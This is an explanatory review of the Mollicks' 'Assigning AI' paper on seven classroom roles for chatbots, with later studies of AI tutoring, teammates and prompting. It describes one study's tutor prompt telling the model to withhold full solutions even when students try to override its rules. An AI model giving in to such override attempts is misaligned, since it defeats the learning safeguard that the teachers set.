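# "Assigning AI": Ethan and Lilach Mollick's Seven Classroom Roles for AI, Their Risks and Their Uptake

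## What the paper proposes and how its prompts and safeguards work

*Assigning AI* (2023), by Ethan Mollick and Lilach Mollick, is a guide for teachers who want their students to learn with a chatbot such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on large amounts of text and respond to written input with text. The Mollicks describe seven roles a chatbot can take in a class: mentor, tutor, coach, teammate, student, simulator and tool. For every role except the tool, they supply at least one prompt, a paragraph of instructions that the student pastes in at the start of a conversation. They also include advice for the teacher and warnings for the student. They ran no experiment, and they present the exercises as ideas for teachers to try.

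Ethan Mollick, an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, works on innovation and entrepreneurship and is faculty director of Wharton Generative AI Labs. Lilach Mollick co-founded the labs and, according to their *About Us* page, develops educational games and AI-based teaching methods.

The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 13 June 2023, at 46 pages. That version contains the prompts, summary table and appendix described below. A 48-page revision, dated 23 September 2023, followed on SSRN, a repository for working papers. The only change to the abstract is an added sentence in which the Mollicks promise prompts for each of the approaches. That same week in September, in *Student Use Cases for AI*, Mollick and Mollick (2023) introduced a series of articles for teachers on the same ideas and renamed the mentor a "feedback generator".

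### Two earlier papers

The Mollicks had started on the subject about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Mollick and Mollick (2022), in *New Modes of Learning Enabled by AI Chatbots*, proposed three assignments that use the chatbot's mistakes. In one, students ask for three scenes that illustrate a concept from class, then rank them from most to least correct and explain the ranking. The worked example is the Abilene paradox, in which a group settles on something that most of its members privately do not want. ChatGPT wrote a scene about aliens who quarrel openly over where to land and never decide, which is a different problem, but ended it with a correct definition of the paradox. A student who can explain the mismatch has understood the concept. The other assignments have students improve an essay that the chatbot wrote and correct its list of the steps in a process such as earning a PhD.

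Three months later, Mollick and Mollick (2023) turned to the teacher's own work in *Using AI to Implement Effective Teaching Strategies in Classrooms*. They picked five teaching methods supported by good research, including frequent low-stakes tests and distributed practice (practice spread out over time), and wrote prompts that teachers could use to quickly produce the quizzes, examples and explanations these methods need. Teachers were to check all of this material before students saw it.

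*Assigning AI* removes that filter by having students talk with the model directly, so no teacher reads its answers before they do. A good part of the paper covers ways to make up for the missing review.

### The seven roles and the argument for them

The table is a condensed version of the Mollicks' summary. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking and learning, transfer is applying something learned in one situation to a new one, and confabulation (also called hallucination) is plausible but false output from an LLM.

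| Role | Purpose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Give feedback | Frequent feedback improves learning, even if students do not take all of it | Students accept faulty feedback without examining it |
| Tutor | Instruct directly | Personalized instruction is very effective | Uneven knowledge; serious confabulation |
| Coach | Prompt metacognition | Reflection and self-regulation improve learning | Tone may not suit the student; bad advice |
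| Teammate | Improve a team's performance | Other viewpoints; teams that work better together | Confabulation; clashes of "personality" |
| Student | Receive explanations | Teaching others is a powerful way to learn | Confabulation and arguing can spoil the exercise |
| Simulator | Provide deliberate practice | Applying knowledge aids transfer | A scenario with the wrong degree of realism |
| Tool | Get tasks done | Students accomplish more in the same time | Students hand over the thinking along with the work |

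The benefits column lists findings about people. It rests on a premise that Mollick and Mollick had stated most plainly in March: many teaching techniques have proven value, but overworked teachers don't have time for them. They argued that AI could be a "force multiplier". *Assigning AI* applies this idea to each role. One-to-one tutoring works, but it is so expensive that few students get it. Reflection after a project helps, but it takes effort, and students often prefer to get on with doing things. No instructor can run a separate role-play for every student in a class and respond to each one. A prompted LLM can provide all of this cheaply, so more students can have it.

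Research on human tutoring shows what human tutors achieve, but the paper's sources do not establish that an AI tutor can do the same. Most of the 39 entries in its reference list are on learning science, expertise and teamwork. Five concern AI: the Mollicks' two earlier papers, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a policy report from the US Department of Education and a Walton Family Foundation report on teachers' and students' use of ChatGPT. None of these is an experiment on learning with an LLM. That is hardly surprising for June 2023, when ChatGPT was half a year old, but it leaves the paper's central claim as a conjecture.

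It is a reasoned conjecture, though. Mollick and Mollick take their account of tutoring from the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues. On that account, tutors help largely by getting students to produce something, such as a restatement of an idea, an answer to a leading question or an explanation of why a step works. If so, a program that asks good questions and waits for answers might provide a good part of the benefit without understanding the student at all. The same goes for coaching, where the benefit comes mostly from the questions and a wrong statement from the model does limited damage. The conjecture looks weaker where students depend on what the model tells them, and the Mollicks themselves call confabulation a "critical flaw" in a tutor.

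Human tutors can also make students put in effort in a way that a chatbot can't, and one of the paper's own safeguards can undermine that effort. To stop students from deferring to a machine, the Mollicks tell them that they are in charge and can direct the chatbot to move on whenever they like. A student who finds a question tiresome can use that permission to avoid the work that was supposed to help them learn.

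Mollick and Mollick (2024) presented new exercises and longer prompts in a follow-up paper, *Instructors as Innovators*. They described the exercises as demonstrations and called for "rigorous research into what works and when".

### Building a prompt

Five of the roles, all but the student and the tool, end with directions for writing one's own prompt. The directions for the mentor are the clearest. The teacher begins by settling the learning goal, say that students should outline a plan for a team project, and then goes through these steps:

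1. Give the model a role: it is a friendly, helpful mentor who gives students advice and feedback about their work.
2. Give it a goal: to comment on the outline in light of the assignment's aim and pinpoint specific ways to improve it.
3. Write step-by-step instructions. The model should introduce itself, ask for the work, wait for the student to respond, and then give balanced feedback with particular attention to whatever elements the teacher has named.
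4. Personalize. If this is a first attempt at an outline, tell the model so, and add that general suggestions about gaps and missing steps will help.
5. Set constraints, for instance that the model may suggest changes but may not revise the work itself.
6. Try the prompt on a great, a middling and a poor piece of work, reading the replies as a student would, and adjust it until it helps.

The role and the goal set the tone and the topic. The step-by-step instructions produce a conversation instead of one long answer, which is why almost every prompt in the paper includes some version of "wait for the student to respond." Without that instruction, an LLM may write the student's side as well, so the simulator prompt also includes the explicit instruction "Do not play my role." Most of the pedagogy is in the constraints. For example, they prevent the mentor from revising the student's work,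 so the student has to do it, and prevent the tutor from giving answers, so it has to offer hints.

The prompts vary slightly by role. For the tutor, the Mollicks add a line on common student mistakes with the topic. For the coach and the teammate, they suggest including examples of the output the teacher wants and considering how hard the model should push students. They report that even with these prompts, the models sometimes failed to ask one question at a time or got stuck on one aspect of a student's story, and that Microsoft's Bing tended to argue.

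So the trial matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Mollick and Mollick expanded it in 2024 into nine checks for teachers, including whether the prompt works repeatedly, whether it still works in a long conversation, whether it suits both strong and struggling students, and what happens when a student argues, refuses to answer or just asks for the solution.

How well a prompt worked also depended heavily on the model. An appendix to the June 2023 paper rates seven prompts on five chatbots (the coach role has two prompts and the tool role has none). ChatGPT with GPT-4 and Bing in Creative Mode, which also used GPT-4, ran all seven. ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5 ran only the student prompt reliably, and the teammate and simulator prompts sometimes. Anthropic's Claude did slightly better, since it could also run the coach's reflection exercise. Google's Bard ran only the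 student prompt. That prompt is the least demanding because the model writes an explanation and two illustrations, and the human finds the faults.

The Mollicks don't say how many trials the chart reflects or define "works", so it is best read as their working notes. Still, it meant that a class using GPT-3.5 could not count on the tutor or mentor prompts at all. By April 2024, the Mollicks reported that their newer prompts generally worked on all "GPT-4 class" models, which by then included Google's Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus. They noted that Microsoft was the only company offering such a model for free.

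### Later tests of roles and "think step by step"

The recipe dates from a time when much advice about prompting rested on people's impressions. In 2025 the Mollicks' lab began to publish tests of such advice. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, repeating each question 100 times per wording. Over the whole set, prompts with "Please answer" and "I order you to answer" scored about the same. On individual questions, their scores could differ by more than 60 percentage points, in either direction and for no reason the researchers could identify.

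The standard setup for this test tells the model that it is "a very intelligent assistant", which is close to assigning it a role. Meincke and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no sign that dropping this instruction noticeably changed the average. Removing a line that prescribed the form of the answer had more effect. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, though the share it got right more often than not barely changed.

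*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of roles directly. It gave nine freely downloadable models 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with and without a line such as "You are an expert in math". Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the line helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. Adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered the score by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Teachers therefore have a reason to be sparing with an AI tutor's biography, at least until they have tested it.

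Assigning the AI a role also leaves much of its behavior unspecified. In an example from *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, the same Claude model described "the persona of a clinician" in three separate conversations. One description included "calm" and "patient", while another included "authoritative". A teacher who wants a patient mentor should therefore specify that in the prompt.

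These results bear only indirectly on the Mollicks' recipe. Meincke and Luz de Araujo, with their colleagues, measured whether a model answers correctly, whereas the line "you are a friendly, helpful mentor" is meant to make the model behave like a mentor. A role could do that well without improving accuracy. But the tests do undercut any hope that calling a model an expert tutor will make it reliable.

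The reflection coach and student prompts both contain the phrase "Think step by step", which asks the model to reason before it replies. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that models specialized for reasoning now do this unasked, and that the instruction may even hinder them. Its example is Mathstral, a mathematics model that solved a problem in full steps when given only the question. The phrase may therefore be unnecessary when a prompt from 2023 is used with a reasoning model today. The argument does not apply to the recipe's step-by-step instructions, which set the order of a conversation (ask this, wait, then ask that), because a model cannot work out by reasoning alone which question a teacher wants asked first.

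The lab's advice has moved in this direction but hasn't abandoned the recipe. As of July 2026, Wharton Generative AI Labs advised users in its *Prompt Library* to start with clear goals, provide step-by-step instructions, add examples of good output, and test repeatedly and across models. It still listed personas as one kind of useful context, alongside documents and explanations.

### Four risks and the rules for students

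Mollick and Mollick name four risks that apply to every role. The first is confabulation, and they warn that sources, facts and quotations are especially likely to be wrong. The second is bias, which a model can pick up in training. The third is privacy, because whatever a student types may become training data. The fourth is what they call instructional risk, chiefly that students use the AI "as a crutch" and let it do the thinking they were meant to learn. Later experiments on tutoring have examined this danger closely.

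The Mollicks' general safeguard is to keep the student as the "human in the loop", who oversees, checks and answers for whatever the AI produces. The instructions for each role repeat the same rules with small changes. Students should check claims against class texts or other trusted sources, and remember that the chatbot is not a person and does not know them. They need not share anything personal. When they finish, they hand in the complete conversation with a paragraph on what they learned, how well the exercise worked and what surprised them. Teachers should demonstrate the exercise in class and let students opt out.

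The rule about checking the AI's output works only for students who know enough to suspect an error. The Mollicks recognize this, and for several roles they require that students have already had some instruction in the topic. That requirement fits the mentor and student roles well but the tutor role poorly, since people seek out a tutor for what they do not yet know.

Requiring students to hand in the transcript is the strongest of the safeguards. The teacher can see what the model got wrong and whether the student did any thinking, and writing the reflection is a small exercise in metacognition. But the case for the seven roles starts from teachers' lack of time, and reading a full conversation from every student would use up a fair part of the time saved. Many teachers will presumably skim the transcripts or rely on the class discussion that the Mollicks also recommend. The reflections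 are also limited because, as Mollick and Mollick pointed out in 2022, feeling that you have learned is not the same as learning. A student's report that the tutor was helpful is little evidence that the student could now pass a test.

The paper's safeguards protect least against bias. None of the six lists of instructions for students mentions it, and a rule to check facts would not catch it. If a model gives gentler or harsher feedback to students of different backgrounds, a student who sees only one conversation can't detect the pattern. Someone has to compare many conversations, and that job again falls to the teacher.

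Under the privacy rule, students should "not feel compelled" to share anything personal, but they aren't asked to withhold it. On the same pages, they are encouraged to give the chatbot plenty of context and tell it where they are struggling. For one of the teammate prompts, students list their team members and each person's skills so that the model can make a chart of names and tasks. The chatbot's records can therefore include classmates who never used it. Under the transcript rule, whatever a student confides to an AI coach about a team that fell apart also goes to the instructor. Teachers can easily fix some of this by having teams use initials and by telling students beforehand who will read the conversation.

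The Mollicks expressly leave aside the long-term risks of AI and the ethics of how companies train it. They returned briefly to the ethics of training in 2024, when they told teachers that training LLMs may violate copyright and often relies on low-wage workers in precarious conditions, and that using these systems can mean giving private data to for-profit companies. They did not recommend for or against using LLMs, and left instructors to decide with their institutions.

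## The AI as mentor, tutor and coach

In all three roles the chatbot asks questions and responds to the answers, but students have to take more on trust in some roles than in others. A coach needs few facts, because the student supplies the experience to reflect on. A mentor comments on work the student has already done. A tutor has to be right about material that is new to the student.

### Feedback from a mentor

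Mollick and Mollick base the mentor role on research about feedback. Mistakes help students learn, particularly when followed by feedback on their own work. Good feedback is balanced, related to the student's goal, specific enough to act on, and given while there is still time to change course.

The prompt turns these findings into a sequence of steps. The chatbot introduces itself and asks what the student is trying to achieve, then asks for their level (high school, college or professional), and then for the work. It comments on strengths and weaknesses in light of the goal and asks the student to revise. If the student wants feedback on the revision, the chatbot compares the two versions. Revision is probably the most important step, since a student can agree with good feedback without acting on it.

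The risk is that students accept bad advice from an AI mentor. The Mollicks consider this manageable as long as students treat the chatbot's view as one opinion among several. Students should see examples of good work beforehand, and the teacher can argue with the feedback during the demonstration. In their written reflection, students explain whether and how they will use the advice. To decide, they have to revisit what they have learned, so evaluating the advice also gives them practice.

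A classroom experiment in *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* gives some support to the rule that the mentor must not revise the student's work. Students who collaborated freely with an AI wrote the best texts while they had it, but students with more limited AI support wrote the best texts afterwards, on their own. The analysis compared only six clusters of students, and the results were of borderline statistical significance.

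Much less is known about whether an AI mentor treats students of different backgrounds alike. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI in schools, found that AI's effect on educational equity was largely unexamined in causal studies. The question matters in practice because the mentor prompt encourages students to describe themselves and their difficulties before the model reads their work. A teacher can run a rough check by submitting the same essay several times and changing only the description of its author.

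### Reflection and premortems with a coach

The coach is meant to encourage metacognition. To learn from an experience, students need some distance from it, so that they can see it from other points of view and draw a general lesson. The same ability helps them plan by imagining what might happen. Mollick and Mollick wrote one prompt for reflecting on an experience and another for planning ahead.

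The reflection prompt is for use after a team project. The coach asks the student to name one challenge that they overcame and one that they or the team did not. It then asks how their understanding of themselves as a team member has changed. If the student says they learned something about leadership, for example, the coach asks for their old view, their new view and a concrete example of the difference. It also asks what might still stop them from applying the lesson.

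The second prompt runs a premortem, a planning exercise associated with the researcher Gary Klein. The student describes a project that has not started, imagines that it has failed, and lists every reason they can think of. The coach then asks how to strengthen the plan. According to the prompt, the exercise works because team members are often too invested in a project to foresee its problems, or reluctant to voice their doubts. Assuming that the project has failed lets them raise problems without seeming disloyal.

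Most of the premortem prompt consists of things the model should leave out. The model must not describe the failure or even assume that it was a bad one. If the student asks for an answer, the model should reply with hints in the form of questions. It should end with a chart of the plan, the possible failures and ways to avoid them, filled in only with the student's own responses. The instruction to look up Klein and his fellow researcher Deborah Mitchell was less well judged, because ChatGPT had no connection to the internet at the time, as the Mollicks note elsewhere in the paper.

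Because the student provides the content, the Mollicks worry less about confabulation here than about the conversation itself. The model may mirror a student's anxious or curt tone, get stuck in a loop or refuse to continue. They recommend running the exercise in class, ideally in teams, with a teacher who reminds students of its purpose and urges them to redirect the chatbot or start again.

Evidence on the coach is thin, and none of it tests these two prompts. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* concludes that AI-supported mentoring can help socioeconomically disadvantaged students regulate their own learning. That system barred the AI from giving answers in place of the student's own work and had rules for safety and escalation, so it was far more controlled than a prompt pasted into a chatbot. In *Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical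 education*, 55.7 percent of 235 written reflections mentioned improved self-awareness, while 25.5 percent raised concerns about over-reliance or inaccurate output. These are students' impressions, and a large experiment on tutoring found that such impressions can be badly wrong.

### The tutor prompt, step by step

The Mollicks wanted a single prompt that could help any student with any topic. The chatbot introduces itself as an upbeat, encouraging tutor and asks what the student would like to learn. It then asks for the student's level and what they already know about the topic, waiting for each answer before asking the next question. This prevents the student from answering only the easy question. Asking about prior knowledge first lets the model choose suitable explanations, examples and analogies.

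Say the student replies that opportunity cost is the price of something. A tutor that follows the prompt might ask what the student would give up by going to a free concert on Saturday night, rather than just supply the right definition. If the student answers "nothing", the tutor gives a hint or asks the student to do part of the task, such as listing other ways to spend the evening. The tutor should try to end each reply with a question so that the student has to keep producing ideas. Once the student seems to understand, the tutor asks them to explain the concept in their own words or give examples, and then ends the conversation.

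The tutor prompt is a good sketch of what human tutors do, but it is hard for a model to follow. It tells the model both to explain the topic and to withhold immediate answers, and explaining a concept like opportunity cost largely gives the answer. The model also has to rely on what students report about their own level and knowledge, which beginners are poorly placed to judge. Finally, the model can check the student's closing explanation only against its own account of the topic. If that account is wrong, a student can repeat the error and be praised for it.

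Mollick and Mollick consider confabulation a greater concern for the tutor than for any other role. The model can include errors in an otherwise sound explanation. The Mollicks still think the exercise may be worth assigning, in part because many people already use chatbots as tutors and students can at least learn where the chatbots fail.

Before assigning the tutor, teachers should try to make it fail pedagogically, by asking outright for the answer, and conceptually, by making the mistakes that students typically make with the topic. They should do this several times on that topic, preferably with more than one model. If the tutor makes things up across several trials, the Mollicks suggest not using it for that topic. This advice is sensible, but a few trials without errors can't rule out an error in the next thirty conversations.

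### Tutoring with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design and prompts in detail.

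About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practiced. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbook and notes, some also had an ordinary chat interface running GPT-4 ("GPT Base"), and some had a version with safeguards ("GPT Tutor").

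Both chatbots had instructions to tutor the student. The GPT Base prompt added little more than the problem and a request to follow the student's instructions carefully. The GPT Tutor prompt contained the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes and how to respond to them. Its instructions were to ask for the student's work before helping, start by giving as little information as possible, and never give the full solution, even if the student tried to override the rules.

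The preprint's estimates, converted to scores out of 100, look like this:

| Condition | Practice, with any AI available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no significant difference) |

The ordinary chat improved students' practice scores but harmed their learning. The safeguards essentially removed the harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice scores did no better on the exam than students who had used a textbook. The estimate is fairly precise, so a true benefit of much more than two points is unlikely.

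The harm may have come from GPT Base teaching students wrong mathematics or from students letting it do the work. To measure its accuracy, Bastani and colleagues systematically applied the Mollicks' advice to break the tutor, sending it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that they affected scores on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to spot, hurt practice scores about as much as logical errors, so students were apparently copying. The message logs are consistent with this, since most GPT Base users asked for solutions, while GPT Tutor users increasingly attempted the problems and asked for help.

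This casts doubt on the Mollicks' ranking of risks, at least for practice problems in mathematics. They treated confabulation as the tutor's main danger, but over-reliance seems to have caused most of the harm. A more accurate model would not fix over-reliance. Today's models get far more high school mathematics right than GPT-4 did in 2023, so a student who copies from one will hand in more accurate homework but may learn just as little.

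Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. The Mollicks had warned in 2022 that feeling you have learned is not the same as learning, and this applied to both groups.

The study tests the ideas behind the Mollicks' tutor prompt, not its wording. (The researchers thank Lilach Mollick, among others, for feedback.) GPT Tutor was designed to give hints and was told about common mistakes, as the Mollicks suggest, but it also had an answer key, and students could neither see nor change its instructions. A student using the Mollicks' prompt can tell the chatbot to stop asking questions. Because the two chatbots in the Turkish experiment differed in several ways at once, the results can't show how much each safeguard contributed. They do show that telling a model to tutor is not enough,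 because GPT Base had that instruction too.

Students who want to check a chatbot's answers may not be able to. In interviews for *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, all 15 participants recalled outdated or made-up output. Many said that wrong answers sounded plausible and were hard to spot without deeper knowledge of the subject, so some avoided using ChatGPT for the foundations of a topic. The study is small, and because it relies on what students remember, it can't measure how many errors they missed.

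### A better result at Harvard

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found a much more favorable result among 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Over two weeks, each student took one lesson with a custom AI tutor and another in class, on surface tension and fluid flow. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems together and get feedback from the instructor. Students learned significantly more with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. In the preprint, the learning gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class, as Liang notes in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*.

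The tutor's design explains much about its results. Students worked through the same activities as in class, and Kestin gave the model the feedback notes he planned to use there, KQED reported. The model therefore had to improvise less of the physics and the lesson, whereas the Mollicks' general prompt leaves both to the model. The researchers see the tutor as a way to introduce difficult material and free class time for advanced problem-solving and group work, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Kestin did not claim that it should replace professors.

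The Harvard and Turkish results are compatible because the Harvard tutor taught new material to undergraduates, while the Turkish one helped high school students practice what a teacher had just reviewed. The Harvard trial was short, so it doesn't show whether a semester of such lessons would work as well once the novelty wore off.

The wider research moderately supports guardrails. In a March 2026 review of 20 causal studies, Fesler and colleagues found that AI tools improved students' work while they had access, but had mixed effects once students worked alone. They also found that tools with pedagogical guardrails looked more promising than general ones. By November, an update of that review, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), covered 52 causal studies. Five of the new studies examined student-facing AI in US schools, while the earlier review had none. Schwartz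 (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that some uses of AI looked more promising than others in the update, but almost all came with caveats.

Larger claims about the average effect of AI deserve suspicion. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All 39 were positive, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Still, better studies don't all find harm. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, had argued in January that AI removes the effort learning requires, but found some cause for optimism after reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomized trials.

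### Getting students to use a tutor

Guardrails are of little use if students ignore the tutor. Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023, asks questions and avoids giving answers, much as the Mollicks recommend, and their paper mentions it as an early example. Three years after the launch, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event" and that "they just didn't use it much" (Barnum, 2026, *Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan*). Khan compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which most won't do.

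Khan later explained in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the remark was about the first version. The redesigned Khanmigo appears inside the practice problems and prompts students to explain how they reached an answer.

A two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools supports Khan's description. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied students who used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The students' achievement rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per term, a small gain similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Although 96 percent of the students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and turned to it in just 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial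 is strong evidence that few students used Khanmigo well, so it provides only weak evidence about how much the tool can help those who do.

The Mollicks' approach partly avoids this problem because the teacher assigns the conversation and collects the transcript. Students then have to open the chat, but they can still complete it without thinking about the replies.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tried to raise engagement by changing which practice problems students received. In a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools, every student had the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students got a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery from their attempts, their code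 edits and the quality of their conversations with the chatbot. It then simulated possible sequences and picked the next problem from four levels of difficulty.

Among the 770 students in the analysis, the personalized group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without digital devices. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling, though the conversion depends heavily on how much progress is assumed for a normal year. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalized group had more productive conversations with the chatbot, and the researchers attribute the gain to greater time and effort.

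Since everyone had the chatbot, the trial did not test whether the chatbot itself helped. The students were also volunteers, as The Hechinger Report pointed out, and a certificate that counted toward college applications gave them a reason to persist. Still, the result exposes a gap in the Mollicks' tutor prompt, which has the AI ask students for their level once, at the start, and gives it no way to choose what they should practice next.

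Another way to raise engagement is to have the tutor step in before students ask for help. In a second experiment in the same Tennessee district, a chatbot appeared automatically, and students could move on only after answering correctly. According to Chalkbeat, students with the chatbot worked more slowly but more accurately, and did slightly better a week later on similar problems without AI. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, describe the delayed gains as marginally significant and concentrated on material that students had practiced. Even a tutor that is hard to ignore may backfire in other settings. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts promising results for middle schoolers with a study in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades.

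## The AI as teammate, student, simulator and tool

As a mentor, tutor or coach, the AI helps students with their own work. Students question its suggestions when it is a teammate, correct its mistakes when it plays a student, and act out a scene when it is a simulator. As a tool, it does what the student asks.

### Two prompts for teams

Mollick and Mollick take their account of teamwork from the researcher Richard Hackman. Teams can outperform individuals, but only if they use what each member is good at. Some members may leave the work to others, and the wish to agree can lead a group to make bad decisions. One teammate prompt deals with the division of labor and the other with groupthink.

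The team-structure prompt is for the start of a project. The chatbot asks the team to describe the project, then to list its members and their skills. If they don't know each other's skills, it tells them that now is the time to find out. It then asks how they would divide the tasks, offers suggestions if they want help, and ends with a chart of names, skills and possible tasks. Much of the benefit probably comes from the questions students have to ask each other to answer the chatbot.

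The devil's-advocate prompt is for use before any important decision. The chatbot asks what the team has decided or is considering, explains that groups can fall into a "consensus trap", and asks for other points of view and possible drawbacks. It can follow up with questions about evidence and assumptions. Despite the prompt's name, the chatbot argues little. Students have to find the weaknesses in their own plan, and the chatbot suggests some only if they struggle. This leaves the thinking to the students, but a team that already agrees may raise only weak objections.

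An AI devil's advocate is appealing partly because people often don't like to question their team's decisions. But students who come to see the AI as a teammate may also avoid challenging it, accept its opinions and let it take the lead. The Mollicks therefore tell students to make their own choices and point out that ignoring the AI's advice, unlike a human teammate's, has no consequences.

### The trouble with human role names

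This risk is a reason to object to the role names. "Mentor", "coach" and "teammate" describe relationships between people, with expectations of trust and goodwill that software can't meet. Teachers have to warn students not to treat the program as a person, but calling it a "teammate" encourages them to do so.

Mollick and Mollick respond by warning students, "It's not a teammate, but it may feel like one", and adding that the AI doesn't know them or their context. Their instructions for the coach contain nearly the same line. The warning is honest, but the teammate prompt undermines it. Students read the warning once, then spend the whole conversation with a model that has introduced itself as their "AI teammate".

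Still, a human role can make students work harder. *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT* (2024) cites research in which students gave shorter, less detailed explanations to an agent than to a partner they believed was human, even when the replies were identical. Some pretense may therefore be useful when the student teaches the AI. It is harder to justify for the teammate role, where the main danger is that students will defer to the AI and a label like "decision checklist" would work almost as well.

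### One day at Procter & Gamble

Research on AI as a member of a student group is still sparse. *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (Yue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a design study with 24 students and notes that little is known about how to design such peers.

The Mollicks helped run a much larger experiment, but with employees. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) studied staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The journal version analyzes results from 791 professionals who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024.

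The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units. They came up with five ideas and developed one into a proposal. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

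Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. The researchers equate these gains with improvements of about 6, 10 and 10 percent. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI did not score significantly higher on average than pairs without it.

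When working alone without AI, technical staff leaned toward technical solutions and commercial staff toward commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used AI.

One result supports the Mollicks' worry about deference. Pairs without AI chose the best of their own five ideas about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for participants with AI. The researchers suggest that chatbots may weaken people's judgment by tending to affirm what they propose, but note that participants may not have used AI for this step. If affirmation is the cause, a team would be better off with the devil's-advocate prompt than with a chatbot that simply helps.

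The experiment measured work output, not learning. The participants had been at the company for more than ten years on average, so they already had a lot of expertise. A student who gets the technical half of a plan from a chatbot may hand in a better plan without learning the material the project was meant to teach. The study also tested the general idea of an AI teammate, not either of the classroom prompts.

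### Correcting an AI student

In the student role, the chatbot plays someone who has studied a topic, and the human plays the teacher. The chatbot asks which topic to explain and how to apply it, perhaps in a poem or a scene from a TV show. It writes a one-paragraph explanation and two applications, then asks what it got right and wrong. If everything is correct, the human has to explain why the applications fit. In the paper's example, on distributed practice, the chatbot's answer was mostly right but omitted one aspect of the concept.

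The exercise draws on research showing that people learn by teaching. To explain a topic, students have to organize what they know, and they often discover that they can't fully explain a familiar idea.

The summary table in "Assigning AI" lists confabulation as a danger of this role, while the text says that the concern is lowest here. These statements seem contradictory, but both can be true because the exercise is to find and explain the model's errors. Students who understand the concept can learn by explaining what is wrong with a faulty scene, but those who don't may remember the scene and learn the wrong thing. The Mollicks therefore reserve the role for students who have already had instruction and practice, and they warn that even these students may miss errors or give in when the chatbot argues.

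Today's chatbots are much less likely than earlier ones to get a standard textbook concept wrong, so students may find little to correct. Explaining why a correct answer is correct is still worthwhile, but a student can offer vague praise instead.

Some researchers have therefore tried to ensure that the AI needs teaching. In *Learning by Teaching*, Yang, Pujara and Li (2025) had undergraduates in a computing course at Queens College in New York write instructions for problems that an LLM couldn't solve alone. One method was to invent rules. For instance, the letters A and B might stand for the digits 0 and 1, with capitals for positive numbers and lowercase for negative ones. The model can't apply this convention until the student explains it. The software ran each set of instructions several times and accepted it only if enough of the answers were correct.

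Students did better than earlier cohorts on assignments and projects, but not on exams. The cohorts may have differed in other ways, and since exam results did not improve, it is doubtful that students could do more on their own.

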